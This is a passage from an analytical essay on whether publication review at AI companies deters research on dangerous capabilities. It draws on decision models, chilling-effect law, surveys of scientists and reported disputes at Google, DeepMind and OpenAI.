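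The agency in the model also wants what is best for society, but a company's review committee may care about both misuse and bad publicity. A researcher who can't tell which concern will decide her case has to allow for both. A finding that embarrasses her employer without helping any attacker might then carry as high a risk of being blocked as instructions for making a weapon.

### Fear of a mistaken refusal

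Lawyers developed their own theory of deterrence while arguing about free speech. Most legal scholars still start from Schauer's (1978) account in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. In that account, a person who is confident that her speech would be lawful may still keep quiet, because a court might wrongly rule against her and because defending herself would be expensive. Schauer treated the theory as a "branch of decision theory". According to Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Schauer separated "benign" deterrence of conduct that the law is meant to stop from the "invidious" chilling of constitutionally protected activity.

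The Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Alabama's libel law required critics of officials to guarantee that all their factual claims were true. The Court thought that critics would withhold even true claims for fear of being unable to prove them in court, and would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

The choice model suggests that vague rules deter researchers mainly because they lead reviewers to make mistakes, which raise the risk of refusal for harmless work. Uncertainty about that risk matters less. A researcher who is sure that her risk of refusal is 10% faces the same odds as one who thinks it is equally likely to be zero or 20%, so both should make the same choice unless the second particularly dislikes not knowing the odds.

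Barring harmless papers by mistake can change what researchers start much more than allowing dangerous ones by mistake. Suppose a clear rule would bar every dangerous paper and no harmless ones, and the company replaces it with a vague rule. The committee now bars 15% of harmless papers and only 60% of dangerous ones. A researcher who accepts at most a 12.5% chance of her paper being barred drops her harmless project. Her colleague, who has the same threshold, still avoids his dangerous project because a 60% chance is far too high.

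Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model the same problem for firms that fear lawsuits. In one of their examples, a company is deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant with a safe design. If there is an accident, a court may mistakenly judge that the design was unsafe and needed extra precautions. Some companies with safe designs therefore never build, although society would have gained from the plants. A regulator that examines designs in advance, and limits liability for those it judges safe, can lead some of these companies to build, even if the regulator sometimes makes mistakes too.

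Their argument holds only if the activity is worth more to society than to the firm. Otherwise, they find no case for using regulation to encourage it. Safety research plausibly meets this condition, because an author gets only a small part of the benefit when other companies fix a fault she found.

A researcher could benefit from an early decision in the same way. Suppose that in the starting case she can get a binding ruling on whether she may publish after she has spent one of the four units of effort. If the answer is no, she moves to the other project and has lost only that unit. She will now begin A at any risk up to 50%, compared with 12.5% without the early ruling. But the reviewer must decide before anyone knows the result. A committee can safely promise to clear a study of how models respond in other languages, but if it promised to clear whatever an open-ended search finds, it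 would be giving up review.

Authors can also protect themselves by cutting material. In a 1984 economics article on vague rules, which Penney cites, Calfee and Craswell argued that people who cannot predict how a court will treat them may take more care than the law requires. Suppose project A has a 15% risk of refusal, which reduces its net value to 4.8, less than the alternative. Leaving out the prompting method would lower the value of the published paper from 10 to 9.5 but reduce the risk to 2%. The trimmed project has a net value of 5.35, so she goes ahead. Whether this is a loss depends on what she cut, because both attackers and people trying to build a defence against the method may have wanted it.

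### How far the legal theory can be trusted

American courts have often struck down laws because the laws might chill speech, but these rulings do not show that chilling is common. Courts can strike down a law for being too vague, or for covering far more speech than it may legitimately restrict, without evidence that anyone has kept quiet. *Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, criticizes the Supreme Court for never saying how much chilling a plaintiff must show.

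In other cases the Court has required more than a claim that speech was chilled. It dismissed *Laird v. Tatum*, a challenge to army surveillance of domestic groups, because the "subjective 'chill'" the plaintiffs described was not a specific enough injury. But in *Meese v. Keene* it let a film exhibitor sue over the government's decision to label three films "political propaganda", after he said that showing them would damage his reputation and his ability to practise his profession. A scientist's fear of losing professional standing is closer to the exhibitor's complaint than to the one in *Laird*. Most publication review, however, involves no government action and so raises no First Amendment claim.

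Courts have a practical reason for relaxing the usual requirements, since people who are too frightened to speak do not get prosecuted and so have no case in which to challenge the law. In *Chilling Effect*, Karst (1986) describes the defendant who does appear in court as a surrogate for them. That may be sensible legal policy, but it doesn't show how many people stay silent.

Penney objects to the theory itself, arguing that there is weak evidence that people weigh legal risks in this way and that chilling effects are mainly a form of social conformity. When people are unsure what is acceptable, they look for a norm and follow it. On this account, a chilling effect leads people to say and do what they think others expect, as well as to stay silent. This description fits rather well the authors who told ICLR reviewers that they could foresee no negative social impact, after a complaint about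 their original statement.

If researchers weigh risks and benefits, telling them that the committee bars only 1% of papers should bring some who had overestimated the risk back to dangerous-capability research. If they follow their colleagues, the figure may have little effect, and they may respond more when a respected colleague publishes such a study and suffers no harm for it. Both theories could be true of the same researcher, who can learn from her colleagues which topics are acceptable and then compare the risks and benefits of those topics.

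### Misjudged odds and unequal risks

In the model, *q* is the risk the researcher believes she faces. If reviewers block 1% of papers but she thinks they block 15%, she drops the project in the starting case. She may base her estimate on one memorable story about a colleague who lost eight months of work, especially if the committee publishes no figures.

Researchers who overestimate the risk of a blocked paper can also stay wrong for longer than those who underestimate it, because they avoid the research and never submit the papers that would show them their mistake. Even if researchers' first guesses were right on average, those who were still wrong after some years would tend to be the ones who overestimated the risk.

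Risk aversion lowers the threshold further, particularly for people early in their careers. In a common model of risk aversion, satisfaction rises with the square root of what a person has. Suppose a doctoral student starts with a reputation worth 3. Publishing A would raise it to 9, a refusal would lower it to 1, and the safer project would raise it to 8. She would accept a risk of refusal of at most 8.6%, compared with 12.5% if she cared only about the average outcome. A professor who starts at 100 and faces the same gains and losses would accept up to 12.3%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the student's reluctance, because the model treats the safer project as certain to succeed, when ordinary projects can fail too.

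### Why researchers might carry on anyway

Many people study dangerous capabilities because they find the work interesting or believe it is important. If a researcher gets three extra units of satisfaction from doing project A, published or not, her threshold in the starting case rises from 12.5% to 50%. If her satisfaction comes from warning the public, she gets those three units only when the paper appears, and the threshold rises to about 36%. A strong wish to publish therefore does not by itself make someone easier to deter, because it makes the project more worth attempting as well as making a refusal more painful.

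Researchers who care about AI safety in general can often find another safety project that is just as satisfying and carries no risk of being blocked, so their motivation gives them less reason to stay with a project that might be. Review is least likely to deter researchers who care about one particular danger and think nobody else will study it.

A barred paper can still do some good, because the invented team's company could use the unpublished result to repair its safeguards. For some researchers, that would be the main reason to do the work. This benefit is likely to be largest for alarming findings, which are the ones that reviewers bar. If an alarming finding is worth 16 to its author when published and 12 when the company keeps it secret, the highest overall refusal rate she will accept rises from 7.1% to 25%. That increase could cancel the extra deterrence from selective review.

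This works only if the company acts on what she finds and she sees it do so. A university researcher has less to rely on, although she can report a fault privately to the developer. A private fix is a poor substitute for publication if other companies' models have the same weakness. Even if review deterred nobody, those companies would still not know about the problem.

Employers can make up for lost publications with promotions and pay. If an employer barred a quarter of papers in the starting case, A would be worth 4 to the researcher, so a bonus worth one unit for choosing A would be enough to keep her on it. The bonus might have to be larger in practice, since some scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Credit inside a company will also be most helpful to researchers who intend to stay, because a future employer cannot read the secret paper.

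Some employees do not choose their projects. If a manager assigns the work, the prospect of review may instead affect who takes the job or which projects the manager thinks are worth assigning.

Managers' incentives can work against safety research even when researchers are willing to do it. *Regulation and responsible innovation*, by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. In the model, anything the investigation finds becomes public. A regulator can act only after the product is on sale, and it can impose a fine only if it has evidence of harm.

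They find that rules which lead the regulator to act efficiently leave the firm with no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator will allow the product unless it learns more, so investigating can only expose the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban the product unless it learns more. The firm could avoid the ban by showing how harmful the product is, but the fine would then take all its profit.

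This suggests that publication review could increase dangerous-capability research. A company that had to publish everything might refuse to fund work that could produce evidence against its product. If it can keep the results private, it may be more willing to let its researchers do the work. Figueroa and colleagues do not model a firm that can hide what it finds, so this is an inference from their result. If it is right, researchers at a company that gave up its power to block papers might propose more dangerous-capability projects, while managers might approve fewer of them.

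## How can research that was never done be measured?

Nobody can count projects that never began, but researchers can estimate how many a rule prevented. They can ask people what they gave up, or compare people who faced the rule with similar people who did not. The most useful studies of both kinds concern political attacks, investigations and patents rather than publication review. Researchers could apply the same methods to AI, but a single company may publish so few papers on dangerous capabilities that even a large effect could not be distinguished from ordinary variation.

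### Asking scientists what they gave up

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had come under political attack. In July 2003 Congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and the House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October a congressional staff member meant to send the NIH a list of ten questioned grants but mistakenly sent one of more than 250. The NIH reviewed them all, judged them sound and kept funding them.

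Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists in 2005 and 2006. She used their answers to write a survey and sent it to all 162 people affected, of whom 82 completed it. About half (51%) said they now removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

About a quarter changed more than their wording. 17% dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7% reframed them, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that the whole quarter eliminated topics. Four people changed their careers: two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

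Nobody had lost a grant, so the scientists were reacting to criticism and to what might happen next time. AI researchers could react the same way to a colleague's long dispute with a review committee, even if the committee eventually cleared the paper.

The interviews also showed that NIH project officers often recommended the deletions themselves, which a survey written in advance might have missed. One scientist said that following their advice could amount to "doing a different project". A researcher studying AI companies would therefore need to ask about informal advice from managers as well as formal decisions by committees.

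Almost half of the scientists did not answer the survey. Three of those invited refused because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic about the study, so the people who took part could have been either more or less cautious than the rest. The 17% who reported dropping a study were 14 of the 82 respondents. If none of the 80 who did not respond had dropped a study, the true share would be about 9%, and if all of them had, it would be 58%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. Kempner also approached only people who already had NIH grants, so the survey would have missed a graduate student who read about the affair and chose another subject.

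The scientists were describing decisions from two or three years earlier, although some checked their old correspondence. They had won and lost other grants since then, and could easily have blamed a famous controversy for a decision that had several causes.

A more serious problem is that Kempner had no comparison group of similar scientists whose grants had not drawn attention. Scientists often drop studies for ordinary reasons, so she could not tell how many would have changed their work anyway. She counted a change only if the scientist attributed it to the controversy, which helps if scientists know why they changed course. Kempner accepts that her study cannot show that the controversy caused the changes.

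A recent survey has the same weakness. SciOPS, a survey programme at Arizona State University, asked academic scientists what they had done since January 2025 out of concern about consequences for their work or careers. Of the 280 who responded, from 131 universities, 55% had edited keywords in research proposals. *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) reports that 47% had reframed their work and 36% had abandoned plans.

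The 36% is about twice Kempner's figure for dropped studies, but the two numbers are not comparable. Kempner asked about one controversy, while SciOPS asked about a period in which the Trump administration changed many policies at once. Just over half of the SciOPS respondents also said their funding had fallen, according to *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, a Techdirt article by two of the researchers. A scientist who dropped a topic for lack of money may remember the decision as caution. The SciOPS survey was not about publication review, so its figures can't be used to estimate how many AI researchers would drop a project because of a review committee.

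A larger survey, Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, has a partial comparison group. By late 2025, 21 American states had laws limiting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. In those states, 29% of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics because of state law or policy. Nationally, 20% did. Some researchers in other states must also have reported avoiding topics, unless more than two-thirds of respondents worked in those 21 states.

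Ithaka S+R surveyed states with and without such laws, and the difference between the two groups is a better estimate of the laws' effect than the full 29% in the 21 states that have them, though the groups also differ in other ways. The response rate was only about 3%, so people who worry about academic freedom could be heavily overrepresented among the 4,003 responses.

### What testimony can show

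Court cases can provide much more detail about individual decisions. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would restrict visas for foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. It later used the policy against people who study or campaign about online misinformation. Matias describes an early-career computer scientist, under the pseudonym Blake, who works on online safety and feared detention and deportation. Blake stayed at home even though he or she was about to look for a job in a field where employers give credit for international talks. In a declaration for a lawsuit against the policy, Blake also reported having "shifted the focus of my research". Another researcher, a content moderation expert with permanent residence, moved to more "politically neutral" topics, according to GBH's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* (2026).

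These researchers feared losing the right to live in the United States, a far worse penalty than losing a publication, and nobody was reviewing their papers. The accounts show that a researcher may change topic because of a rule before anyone enforces it against her, but they can't show how often this happens, because lawyers choose who testifies.

In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia had to decide whether the coalition could sue over a government policy. He needed to find only that the policy had impaired the coalition's work. A social scientist would want to know how many of its roughly 500 members had changed what they study. The government argued that the researchers' fears were subjective and that any harm came from their own voluntary choices. The judge thought the second argument had "some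 force, but not enough". Officials had already acted against the leaders of two organisations in the coalition, and had warned others in the same field to "reverse course". The judge held that a harm can be traced to a policy if it results from people's predictable reactions to that policy.

One coalition member told the court that they would be substantially more likely to resume public work with the coalition if the policy ended. Researchers can now test that kind of claim, because the court suspended the policy in July 2026. If members return to the topics and events they gave up, that will strengthen the evidence that the policy drove them away, but their continued absence would be harder to interpret, because a temporary court order may not reassure someone who could still be deported later.

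### Comparing publication records

Publication records don't rely on anyone's memory, and they cover people who would never answer a survey. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used them in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* to study a series of NIH investigations. In August 2018 the NIH's director wrote to American universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases concerned China.

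Jia and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that a policy affects and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. Their affected group was 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. The table gives yearly averages for papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

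| Group and outcome | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, scientists with ties to China | 5.9 | 5.8 | −0.1 |
| Papers, comparison group | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Citations, scientists with ties to China | 341.9 | 127.5 | −63% |
| Citations, comparison group | 105.8 | 44.1 | −58% |

The citation figures need a comparison group. Citations to papers by the scientists with ties to China fell by 63%, but citations to the comparison group's papers fell nearly as much, because newer papers have had less time to collect them. If the scientists with ties to China had followed the comparison group's trend, they would have kept 42% of their earlier citations. They kept 37%, which is about a tenth less than expected.

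The full analysis compared scientists with their own earlier records and adjusted for differences such as past productivity. The results were similar, with the number of PubMed papers falling by 2.1% and citations by 10.1%. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell because the scientists' work became less important or because other people became less willing to cite them.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the investigations. To check this, Jia and colleagues looked at earlier years and found that citations to the affected scientists' work began to fall behind only after 2018. COVID-19 disrupted work with China in particular, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline, which began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. The pandemic may have contributed to the later part of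 the decline.

Publication records do not show why scientists published less, so Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of them in the life sciences and medicine. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, one of whom had nearly closed their laboratory. Others had lost access to Chinese students, equipment or collaborators. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and several said they had changed the direction of their research as a result. Only that reluctance is a chilling effect, so the 2.1% and 10.1% figures combine the direct effects of the investigations with the effects of fearing them.

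Other results suggest that fear mattered. Scientists at universities with publicly reported investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, but one would expect them to do worse if the damage came only from lost grants. The estimates may also understate the long-run damage, because the data end in 2021 and a joint project that someone decided not to start in 2019 might not have produced a paper until later.

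The method is harder to apply to publication review because a review committee reduces the number of published papers by refusing some, whether or not it deters research. The NIH was not blocking papers in the case Jia and colleagues studied, so fewer papers meant less research, or at least less productive research. In the earlier example of a strict reviewer and 100 intended projects, 80 papers appear if nobody is deterred and the reviewer bars 20, but also if 19 authors stay away and the reviewer bars one. A public database would show 80 papers in both cases, so it could not distinguish deterrence from refusal.

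To separate them, someone would have to run a difference-in-differences analysis on submissions to the committee. Companies hold the records of those submissions. The records would have to include papers that authors withdrew after an informal warning as well as those the committee formally considered.

### Changes that a count of papers can miss

If researchers replace open-ended searches with safer benchmark studies, review could narrow research without reducing the number of papers.

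*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) measured this kind of change in the opposite direction, after restrictions were relaxed. In the late 1990s, NIH agreements made it easier for academics to use certain patented genetically engineered mice. Other engineered mice were not part of the agreements, so they served as the comparison. The study linked each mouse to a scientific paper and followed the later research that built on it.

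Research using the newly accessible mice increased, mostly because scientists took it in more varied directions. One measure of variety was the number of keywords in each citing paper that no earlier paper about that mouse had used, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Greater openness also brought in new researchers. It did not reduce the creation of new mice, although the usual argument for strong patents is that people will invent less without them.

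The patents restricted the use of the mice, but scientists could already read the papers about them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a reviewer who allows a paper but withholds the model or the testing tools. The study suggests that withholding them could reduce the variety of others' follow-up research. It does not show whether the original author would have chosen a different project if she had expected the restriction.

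Counting keywords could also mislead in a field where researchers are nervous. Kempner pointed out that searching the NIH database for controversial words could not reliably show whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen, because scientists had removed those words from their applications. An AI researcher might likewise replace "bioweapon" with "misuse risk" and change nothing else. To detect changes in the research itself, experts would have to read the methods sections, preferably without knowing whether each paper came before or after the rule.

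Another approach is to look for a chilling effect directly, in permitted work close to the boundary of a rule. *Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) tested an assumption in American case law that laws have a chilling effect only on speech. It studied restrictions on late-term abortion, as Dorf (2015) explains in *Measuring the Chilling Effect of Late-Term Abortion Limits*. Abortions shortly before the legal cutoff remain permitted, so if a new restriction makes those less common too, compliance cannot be the reason.

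For AI, a researcher could sort projects into those a company's policy would bar, those that are similar but permitted, and those unrelated to misuse. Suppose the policy bars methods for getting chemical weapons instructions out of a model. A study of whether the model refuses such requests in several languages would fall into the second group, and a study of how well it summarises novels would fall into the third. A decline in the number of projects in the second group but not the third would suggest a chilling effect.

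This comparison is harder with publication review than with a cutoff measured in weeks, because companies' policies can be vague and people would disagree about which projects are permitted. Displacement can also hide the effect. If the policy deters 15 researchers from permitted projects, but 12 others move into those projects from barred work, the number working on permitted projects falls by only three. One would have to follow individual researchers to see both movements.

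### A study of AI researchers

To measure the effect of publication review in AI, researchers could combine an experiment, a register of ideas and a comparison between companies. Each would help with a weakness in the others.

The experiment would give researchers short descriptions of two projects and ask which they would start. One might be a search for ways around a model's safeguards, and the other a study of how well the model handles long documents. A computer would randomly set the chance that the company bars publication of the first project at zero, 2%, 10% or 25%. It would also vary what happens after an unfavourable decision, such as a total ban, a redaction or a six-month delay. Because the assignment is random, the researchers who see zero would be the comparison group that Kempner lacked. The share choosing the first project at each level would show how quickly researchers switch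 to the second as the risk rises.

Before showing any projects, the experimenter should ask each person how likely they think refusal is at their workplace, because real decisions depend on that belief rather than on the odds in the project descriptions.

The experiment would need a fairly large sample. If 50% of people choose the dangerous-capability project when there is no risk and 40% choose it when the risk is 10%, an experiment with one choice per person needs about 385 people in each group, or 770 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For comparison, the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers got 373 answers to its question about review. Asking each person to make eight choices would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of eight, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

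Researchers' answers might still differ from how they would behave, because choosing the bolder project in a questionnaire carries no risk. A funder could test real decisions by randomly sending researchers one of two versions of a grant invitation, only one of which gives the funder the right to review papers before publication. It would then compare how many people applied to each version and what they proposed.

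A project register would record real ideas before a manager or committee had approved them. Each researcher would enter a broad topic, the date and her estimate of the chance that review would block the paper. Every three months she would note whether she had started, changed, moved or dropped the project, and why. These regular entries would largely remove the need to rely on researchers' memories. Analysts could also compare researchers' estimates with the committee's later decisions.

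Researchers drop most of their ideas, so the number dropped would mean little by itself. Suppose that they drop 60 of every 100 ideas about dangerous capabilities before a company tightens its rules, and 72 afterwards. Over the same period, the number for other topics rises from 60 to 65, perhaps because everyone is busy with a new model. Five of the 12 extra ideas would probably have been dropped anyway, so the estimated effect of the tighter rules is seven more ideas dropped per 100.

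People may keep their most sensitive ideas out of the register, especially if their employer can read it. Kempner's experience with fears of a subpoena suggests this would be an obstacle. An outside organisation would therefore have to hold the data. It should also store only general descriptions, because a detailed list of dangerous experiments that nobody has tried would be an information hazard. Even then, the register would miss researchers who have learned not to think about such projects.

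Companies change their review policies at different times, so they can be compared. If one company tightens its rules in 2027 and another in 2029, the second can serve as a comparison for the first in 2028. This would separate the effect of the policy from the effects of industry-wide events, such as the release of a much more capable model. But after 2029 the first company may be a poor comparison for the second. If the first company's researchers are still learning what the committee will refuse, their research will still be changing, and the second company's policy will seem to have less effect than it does.

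The events that lead a company to change its rules can also affect how much research it does. A company may tighten its rules because its latest model turned out to be dangerous, and the same discovery could lead it to assign more people to dangerous-capability research. Research might then increase after the change even if the rules discouraged it. Studies of pathogen rules face a similar problem when an outbreak or attack prompts both new restrictions and new funding. A researcher could limit the problem by concentrating on rule changes with an unrelated cause, such as a merger that brings one company's staff under another's policy.

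### Why one company is too small

Suppose a company publishes an average of 40 papers a year on dangerous capabilities, and a new review policy reduces that average to 32. Losing one paper in five would matter a great deal, but comparing the year before the policy with the year after would probably not reveal the loss.

Even without any change in policy, the number of papers varies from year to year. If papers appear independently of each other, the variance of a yearly count is about equal to its average. The variances of the two years add up, so the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

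√(40 + 32) = √72 ≈ 8.5.

If review reduced the expected number of papers from 40 to 32, a researcher using the usual statistical threshold would detect the fall only about 16% of the time. If she observed exactly 40 papers and then 32, her 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 25 papers to a rise of about nine. She could not conclude that review had no effect, though a company might be tempted to report the result that way.

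To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, she would need about nine years of data from before it and another nine from after. Few AI companies have existed that long with the same policies. A comparison group is still necessary, but it adds random variation. If the comparison company also publishes 40 papers a year, the standard error rises to about 12.3. A much larger comparison group, such as all papers on other AI topics, would add little variation.

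Combining data from several companies would help more. If ten companies each went from 40 papers to 32, the total would fall by 80 with a standard error of about 27, and a researcher would detect the change about 85% of the time. That percentage is optimistic because papers are not independent. One team may publish four papers from the same project, and one frightening incident may change behaviour at all ten companies at once. Jia and colleagues could detect a change of about 2% because they had records for more than 113,000 scientists.

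A drop in research would also be easier to detect by counting something more common than papers. A company that publishes 40 papers a year might add 300 entries to its project register. If entries fell by a fifth, from 300 to 240, the drop would be more than two and a half times its standard error of about 23. This is a strong practical reason to study ideas and proposals, even though they are harder to obtain than published papers.

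### Where the missing papers went

If the study finds fewer papers, we still need to know what happened to the research. Researchers may have finished it and kept it secret, taken it elsewhere or never done it, and each of these leaves different evidence.

| What happened | Inside the company | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| The team finished the research and kept it secret | Staff time and computing use continue, and there is an internal report | Perhaps a repaired safeguard or a private warning to another developer |
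| The research moved | Work stops, often when someone leaves | The same people publish on the topic elsewhere |
| The researchers abandoned it | Work stops or never starts | The same people publish on other topics or not at all |

Public records can reveal some displacement if the researcher follows people instead of employers. Jia and colleagues used the addresses on papers to check whether scientists had left the United States. Those with ties to China were somewhat more likely to have left after 2018, but too few left to explain the fall in output. The team also found that work with other countries had not replaced the lost work with China. A similar study in AI would follow authors for several years after they changed jobs, since a move can itself delay their next paper.

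Secret research is hard to distinguish from abandoned research because both can leave no public trace. Historians who study secret patents can sometimes wait for governments to release the files, but a company has no obligation to release its internal reports. An outside auditor could read the company's review committee records and internal project lists under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals. For example, the auditor might find that of eight missing papers, the committee barred three, researchers never submitted another two, one project moved to a university and two never started. Only the last two would be research that nobody did, and the auditor would still have to ask the people involved whether review was the reason.

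Some projects would fit more than one row. A team might finish half of its planned experiments, write an internal report and then stop because it expected the committee to refuse the paper. This would look like secrecy, although even the company would not have the results of the other half. The auditor would therefore need to compare each report with the original plan, which is possible only if someone wrote the plan down before the team began to worry about review.

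## What have publication controls inside AI companies done to research?

AI companies have used publication review to delay papers and soften their wording, and some staff say companies have also blocked papers. Several researchers have left at least partly because of it. There is much less evidence that review has changed which AI projects people start, since most of the detailed accounts come from researchers who left and went on to similar work elsewhere. The reported reasons for holding papers back were mostly commercial or reputational and seldom concerned misuse.

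### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual check for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report reprinted in Insurance Journal, describes the review based on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Google listed dozens of other sensitive topics, including China, the oil industry, COVID-19 and bias in its own services. Google told staff that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

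This consultation was partly an ex ante control because it came before the research, but managers could still step in at the end. Shortly before the publication of a study on recommendation systems, which choose what to show users of services like YouTube, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The authors then removed every reference to Google products. Their draft had warned of disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, while the published version said such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

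Review changed two other papers less. An unnamed source told Reuters that company reviewers had asked for a softer reference to Google Translate's mistakes in one paper, but the published version still mentions that the authors had to fix inaccurate translations. The other paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. The authors removed a discussion of copyright and European privacy law, and Google published the paper with its main finding intact. The cut would have mattered little to a security researcher, though a regulator might have wanted the legal discussion.

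Reuters saw or heard some of the drafts and correspondence, so the policy's existence and several of the edits are fairly well documented. Four staff researchers, including the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, made the broader charge that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Google declined to comment on the report. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president, had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Work on harms had plainly not stopped, but nobody knows how many papers on them Google would have published without the review.

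Reuters described long negotiations between authors and reviewers but did not mention an independent body that authors could appeal to, like the second committee Navaie proposed. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell, left that December after a dispute over a paper on how AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalised groups. She said Google had fired her for questioning an order not to publish, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dean objected that the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

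A colleague who watched that dispute might have concluded that a refusal could lead to a fight that endangered her job. In the earlier choice between two projects, the researcher would accept at most a 12.5% risk of refusal when a barred paper was still worth 2 to her. If she fears that a refusal will lead to such a fight, and values that outcome at −10, the limit falls to 5%.

### The embargo at DeepMind

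Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, reportedly restricted publication for competitive reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and some papers faced a six-month embargo (relayed by Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The embargo covered generative-AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

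DeepMind reportedly barred other papers completely. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers on the vulnerabilities of other companies' systems because it did not want to appear "hostile".

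The papers on vulnerabilities are the closest of these to dangerous-capability research. If a reviewer feared misuse, the author could remove the attack method or wait for the other company to fix the vulnerability. She could do much less if the reviewer worried about offending a competitor, because the paper would be just as awkward after the fix.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. It therefore acknowledged that its policy had changed. The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed scientists for its account of which papers management blocked and why, including one who said that being unable to publish was a "career killer".

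Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left DeepMind a few weeks before the *Financial Times* report, supported part of this account under his own name. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers should be free of public relations "puff" and legalistic hedging, but found that DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs. He chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so his account does not confirm the embargo or any particular refusal.

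Carlini also warned that an outsider who looked at his publications might think he had been "publishing just fine", when he had managed it only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

Slow approval can deter a researcher even when permission is always granted. In the starting case of the earlier model, the dangerous-capability project was worth only one unit more to her than the alternative, ignoring any risk of refusal. If the effort of arguing with reviewers outweighs that one unit, she will choose the other project. A guaranteed six-month delay would have the same effect if it removed more than a tenth of the paper's value, perhaps because another team might publish first.

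### Economic research at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known dispute over publication was about economics. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that the company had become more "guarded" about publishing research that showed AI could harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had quit in frustration. Landymore's *Closed Book* attributes the claim about the departures to four sources. One of those who quit was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

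*Wired* also saw a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff after the departure. Kwon argued that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, the company had to "take agency for the outcomes", though he did not want it to avoid hard subjects. An economist could read this as a request to propose solutions alongside bad news or as a warning to be careful about bad news, and the two readings would affect her choice of project very differently.

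OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Both the expansion and the complaints could be real, because a team can grow while its managers become more selective about which results they release. Chatterji reported to the company's head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This reporting line suggests public relations could influence decisions about papers, but it isn't evidence that anyone blocked one.

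Concern about misuse would be a poor explanation for holding back such research, because a forecast of job losses does not help anyone build a weapon. If *Wired*'s sources are right, the case shows how a company treats embarrassing results, but it is weak evidence of how the company would treat dangerous ones.

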